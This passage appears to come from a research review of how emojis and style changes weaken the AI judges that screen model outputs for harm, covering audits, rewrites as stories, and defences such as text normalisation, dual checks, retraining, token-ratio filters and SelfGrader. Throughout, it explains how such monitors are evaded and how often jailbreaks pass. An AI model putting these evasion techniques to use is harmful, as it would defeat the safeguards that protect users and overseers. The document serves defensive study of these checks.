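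Safety judges can do far worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 6,642 answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. People rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant with the harmful request), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four safety judges did little better than guessing. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, judged 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests correctly, and 58% of another's. Mu found that the same classifier was right 88.3% of the time on the first of the two datasets.

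The way answers were selected explains much of this gap. The auditors had people label only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted their budget. People rated 5,205 of the 6,642 answers (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful, but it also states that there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which is only possible if the harmless group was large.) Much of the reported success of some attacks therefore came from harmless answers that a judge had flagged as harmful.

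The audit is therefore mainly evidence that judges overcount harm in jailbroken answers. It can't show how often they miss harm, because the human labellers never saw the answers that the first judge passed as safe. It casts doubt on the emoji test's starting ratios in particular, since some of the answers flagged without emojis may have been false alarms. It also weakens any argument that judges are right because they agree, since on some requests in the audit they were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

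In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in the other direction, that a change of form alone can make judges miss harm. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person then labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The harm had stayed the same, so any change in a judge's error rate came from the style.

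Formatting the harmful answers as bullet points barely reduced the judges' ability to detect them, but turning them into stories reduced it a lot. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 original answers and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 2 to 1. Deliberate additions to the answers caused even more misses, and some made WildGuard miss all 50.

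The results from Eiras and colleagues make it more plausible that emojis fooled some judges in the jailbreak test too. Unlike the emoji test, their study included a human check that the new versions were as harmful as the old ones.

Such a check needn't cover every answer. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use pictures, one person labelled 250 answers from all four experimental conditions. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones would have changed the success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and by 3.4 or less in the others, which would not have changed the study's conclusions. In the emoji test, a 7.2-point correction to one of the two conditions would be enough to erase the drops for GPT-4 and Gemini, but not those for ShieldLM and WildGuard.

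## Defences and what later tests found

If emojis mislead a judge by splitting words, the direct defence is to rejoin the words before the judge reads them. Wei and colleagues tried this by telling a second language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to remove unnecessary symbols from the response, then having the judge label the cleaned copy. They note that a single separator repeated through a text is fairly easy to detect, but that varying it from word to word makes detection harder.

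The paper shows one failure, in which the separator was more complicated than a plain emoji. The cleaner changed the meaning of a harmful response, making it harmless. The judge labelled this cleaned copy safe, and the user received the harmful original. Wei and colleagues give no failure rate. In the project's progress report, SoS-VO calls the cleaning "partially effective" and says mixed separators weakened it significantly, but it gives no numbers either.

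The judge was right in that example, because the copy it read was harmless. The system failed because it released a different text from the one it judged. Releasing only the cleaned copy would have given the user harmless text. But then every answer would pass through a rewriting model, which could damage harmless ones, for instance by deleting symbols that code needs. The extra model call would also add cost and delay.

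A newer model would probably clean text better than gpt-3.5-turbo. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many models still performed notably well on text with several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. However, they did not test how faithfully models can restore such text.

### Cleaning by fixed rules

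Fixed rules can't invent a new meaning in the way a language model can. The usual approach is normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same character into one standard form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written text, describes a typical sequence in its preprocessing pipeline:

1. Replace look-alike letters, such as Cyrillic ones, with their Latin counterparts.
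2. Turn curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions into plain characters.
3. Strip accents and similar marks.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Collapse repeated spaces.

These steps take almost no computation and always give the same result, but none of them removes a visible emoji, so "air🙂port" would come out unchanged. Deleting the emoji would give "airport", but would also turn "hello🙂there" into "hellothere". Replacing it with a space would give "hello there" but also "air port", and spaces alone were enough to make the open judges miss more harmful responses. A dictionary check could settle many of these cases by joining the pieces only when they form a known word.

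Rules also work best against tricks that their writers already know. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured this on a different task, in which an attacker tries to steer a model's choice among several options. Rules fixed in advance lowered the success rate of Unicode tricks from 34.9% to 23.7%, while rules written with knowledge of the tricks lowered it to 1.5%. The second set also raised the success rate of attacks that flood the input from 21.6% to 26.6%. A rule that removes every emoji may therefore be much less effective against a new separator.

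Deleting every emoji can also remove meaning that the judge needs. A knife emoji after "See you after school" may turn an ordinary message into a threat, and a judge that reads only the cleaned copy can't tell the two versions apart. Llama Guard does respond to such cues, as a rude emoji after a phrase tended to raise its "unsafe" probability. Moving the emoji to the end of the word instead, so that "air🙂port" becomes "airport 🙂", would restore the word and keep the cue, though a smiley could still make the judge less likely to flag the message.

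### Judging both copies

A system can judge the original response as well as the cleaned copy. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, recommends "dual-view checks" of the raw and the standardised text, with a log of the characters that cleaning dropped. The recommendation concerns invisible characters, and Schwarz doesn't measure how well it works. If the same check were used for emojis, the judge would label both copies, and the system would block the response if either label was "unsafe".

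Checking both the original and the cleaned copy catches everything that either check would catch alone. In the fixed-text test, Llama Guard flagged 81.3% of the intact responses and 39.0% of those with emojis at random positions. The two checks together would therefore flag at least 81.3% if the cleaner restored every word, and would still flag the 39.0% if the cleaner were useless. A harmful response could still get through in the way Wei and colleagues showed, if the emojis mislead the judge on the original and cleaning has made the copy harmless.

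Flagging a text when either check flags it can raise the false alarm rate. Suppose each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, or 200 out of 10,000. If both flag the same 200, the combined rate stays at 2%. If they flag entirely different texts, it rises to 4%, or 400 texts. If their errors are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.

The real false-alarm rate should be near the lower end of the range. Cleaning leaves most ordinary texts unchanged, and a judge that always gives the same text the same label can't add a false alarm on an identical copy. If cleaning changes only 1,000 of the 10,000 texts and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the changed copies, the second check adds at most 20 false alarms, bringing the total to at most 2.2%. The system also needs to run the judge a second time only on those 1,000 texts.

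### Retraining the judge

Developers can instead train the judge to handle split words by giving it altered texts with the correct labels. Erichson's team did this with Llama Guard. According to the SoS-VO progress report, the retrained model detected more harm in emoji-altered text but still missed some answers from the CodeChameleon and Jailbroken prompts. With DeepInception and ReNeLLM, it sometimes gave more "unsafe" labels, which surprised the team. The report gives no numbers for these results.

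It's hard to tell how much the retraining helped, because some of the jailbroken answers may not have been harmful. A judge trained mostly on harmful emoji-filled texts could also learn to treat emojis as a sign of harm. The training data should include harmless texts altered in the same way to prevent this, and the test should count false alarms on them. SoS-VO doesn't mention either step.

Retraining and normalisation can also interfere with each other. *DeBERTa-ConPara* first normalised both the training texts and the texts to be checked, but found that this removed the altered examples from which the detector could learn. It then switched to training on raw text and normalising only at the time of use. Retraining also requires access to the judge's weights, so a company that rents a commercial judge usually has to leave retraining to the provider.

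### Counting characters per token

Another defence is to look for signs of splitting without restoring the words. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) divide the number of characters in a text by its number of tokens. The result is high for ordinary English and low for unusual text, which breaks into short pieces. "Airport" as one token has 7 characters per token. If the emoji takes one token, "Air🙂port" has 8 characters in three tokens, or about 2.7 characters per token.

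Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: reversed text, binary, Base64 (which rewrites data as letters and digits), a cipher that shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, and "leetspeak" (which replaces some letters with digits). They ran the originals and the encoded versions, about 120,000 prompts in all, through four tokenizers. For each tokenizer they chose a threshold, between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, below which a prompt counted as encoded. Accuracy for a single encoding ranged from 99.1% to 99.8% across encodings and tokenizers.

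The researchers give no separate false-alarm rate, but their accuracy figures limit how high it can be. Each comparison used equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts. With 1,000 of each, the 99.8% accuracy for the Llama 3.2 tokenizer means four errors, so at most about 0.4% of plain prompts raised false alarms. The same reasoning gives limits of about 0.8% with the Qwen 3 and GPT-4o tokenizers and 1.2% with Gemma 3's. These limits may be slightly too low, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The method also mistakes ordinary Chinese and Arabic for encoded text unless a second tokenizer helps tell them apart.

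Zychlinski and Kainan tested only encoded prompts, not emojis inside model responses, but their own example allows a rough estimate of how the filter would handle emojis. A passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. If emojis split 50 of its words, and each split adds one character and two tokens, the passage has 663 characters and 228 tokens, or 2.91 characters per token, just under the threshold of 2.92. With ten splits, the ratio is 4.2, and the filter would not flag the passage. For mixed texts, Zychlinski and Kainan propose checking a few tokens at a time, which should also help with scattered emojis, but they give only one example.

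The count takes almost no extra computing, since the system has to tokenize the text anyway. But it measures how unusual a text is, not how harmful, so it would also flag a harmless answer written with emojis. It therefore seems better suited to choosing which responses to clean and judge again than to blocking responses.

### Scoring with number tokens

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model gives its verdict. The method prompts a general-purpose model to grade how malicious a user's query is, normally from 0 to 100. It then takes an average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of having the model write a number. If the model assigned a probability of 60% to 90 and 40% to 80, the grade would be 86.

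A second prompt asks how harmless the same query is. With m for the malicious grade and b for the harmless one, the final score is:

s = ½m + ½(100 − b)

A query with m = 80 and b = 10 scores 85, and the system blocks anything above 50. Without the second question, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%. The prompts also contain graded examples, which matter even more for detection. Without them, the share of attacks that passed rose from 2.5% to 70.3%.

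Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on attacks with emojis inserted. They put the emojis in the user's query, not in the response, and the guard models checked that query before the target model answered. The appendix mentions seven benchmarks, but its table lists six sets of attacks. Llama Guard let through 90.48% of these attacks on average, but it also let through a large share of attacks without emojis.

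| Attack set | Prompts | Passed Llama Guard, no emojis | Passed Llama Guard, emojis | Passed SelfGrader, no emojis | Passed SelfGrader, emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual jailbreaks | 1,000 | 56.2% | 62.4% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 100 | 38.0% | 87.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 47.0% | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 84.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | 315 | 95.2% | 100% | 11.8% | 0% |
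| ActorAttack | 600 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of the six sets** | | 70.05% | 90.48% | 2.51% | 2.18% |

Llama Guard let through an average of 70.05% of prompts without emojis and 90.48% with them, an increase of about 20 points. Most of that increase comes from GCG and AutoDAN, two small sets in which the pass rate rose by almost 50 points. The average gives each set equal weight regardless of size. If both tests used the set sizes in the table, the share of all prompts that passed rose from about 74% to 82%.

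Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it passed the guard and the target model, Llama 3 8B, then gave a harmful answer. With Llama Guard in place, the average success rate fell from 9.20% to 6.72% when they added emojis. The fall came from ActorAttack, whose success rate dropped from 22.7% to 4.0%. DrAttack's success rate rose from 10% to 16%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that emojis do not weaken SelfGrader. Its average across the prompt sets supports this, but in the largest set, the number of manual jailbreaks that passed rose from 13 to 91 out of 1,000 when emojis were added. Over all the prompts, the number that passed rose from about 52 to 95, even though no Bengali prompts passed with emojis. SelfGrader still let through far fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

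SelfGrader's false-alarm rate averaged 1.9% on harmless prompts without emojis and reached 6.3% on a set chosen to look harmful. Zhang and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts with emojis, so SelfGrader may have blocked some attacks only because they looked odd. The method adds little delay and memory use when the target model also acts as the grader, but it needs the model's raw scores for each token, which some commercial providers don't share. SelfGrader reads the query, so it might stop a response-side attack by blocking the prompt that asks for emojis, but this is also untested.

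### Newer guard models

No published test appears to have run the original response-side attack on a guard model released in 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison includes two versions of GuardReasoner, a 2025 guard that reasons before giving its verdict. One version reads prompts and the other reads responses, but the emoji test included neither. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026), which cites the Emoji Attack, tests prompts rather than responses, as Gopinadh and Hussain did.

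Developers' own documents don't fill the gap. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* model card, the company refined how this small filter divides text so that it would resist "whitespace manipulations and fragmented tokens". Meta's description of the change includes no test result. The filter also does a different job from a judge of responses. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page describes it as a detector of jailbreaks and injected instructions that labels its input "benign" or "malicious". Even a strong result on split words in prompts would not show whether Meta's response-checking guards had improved.
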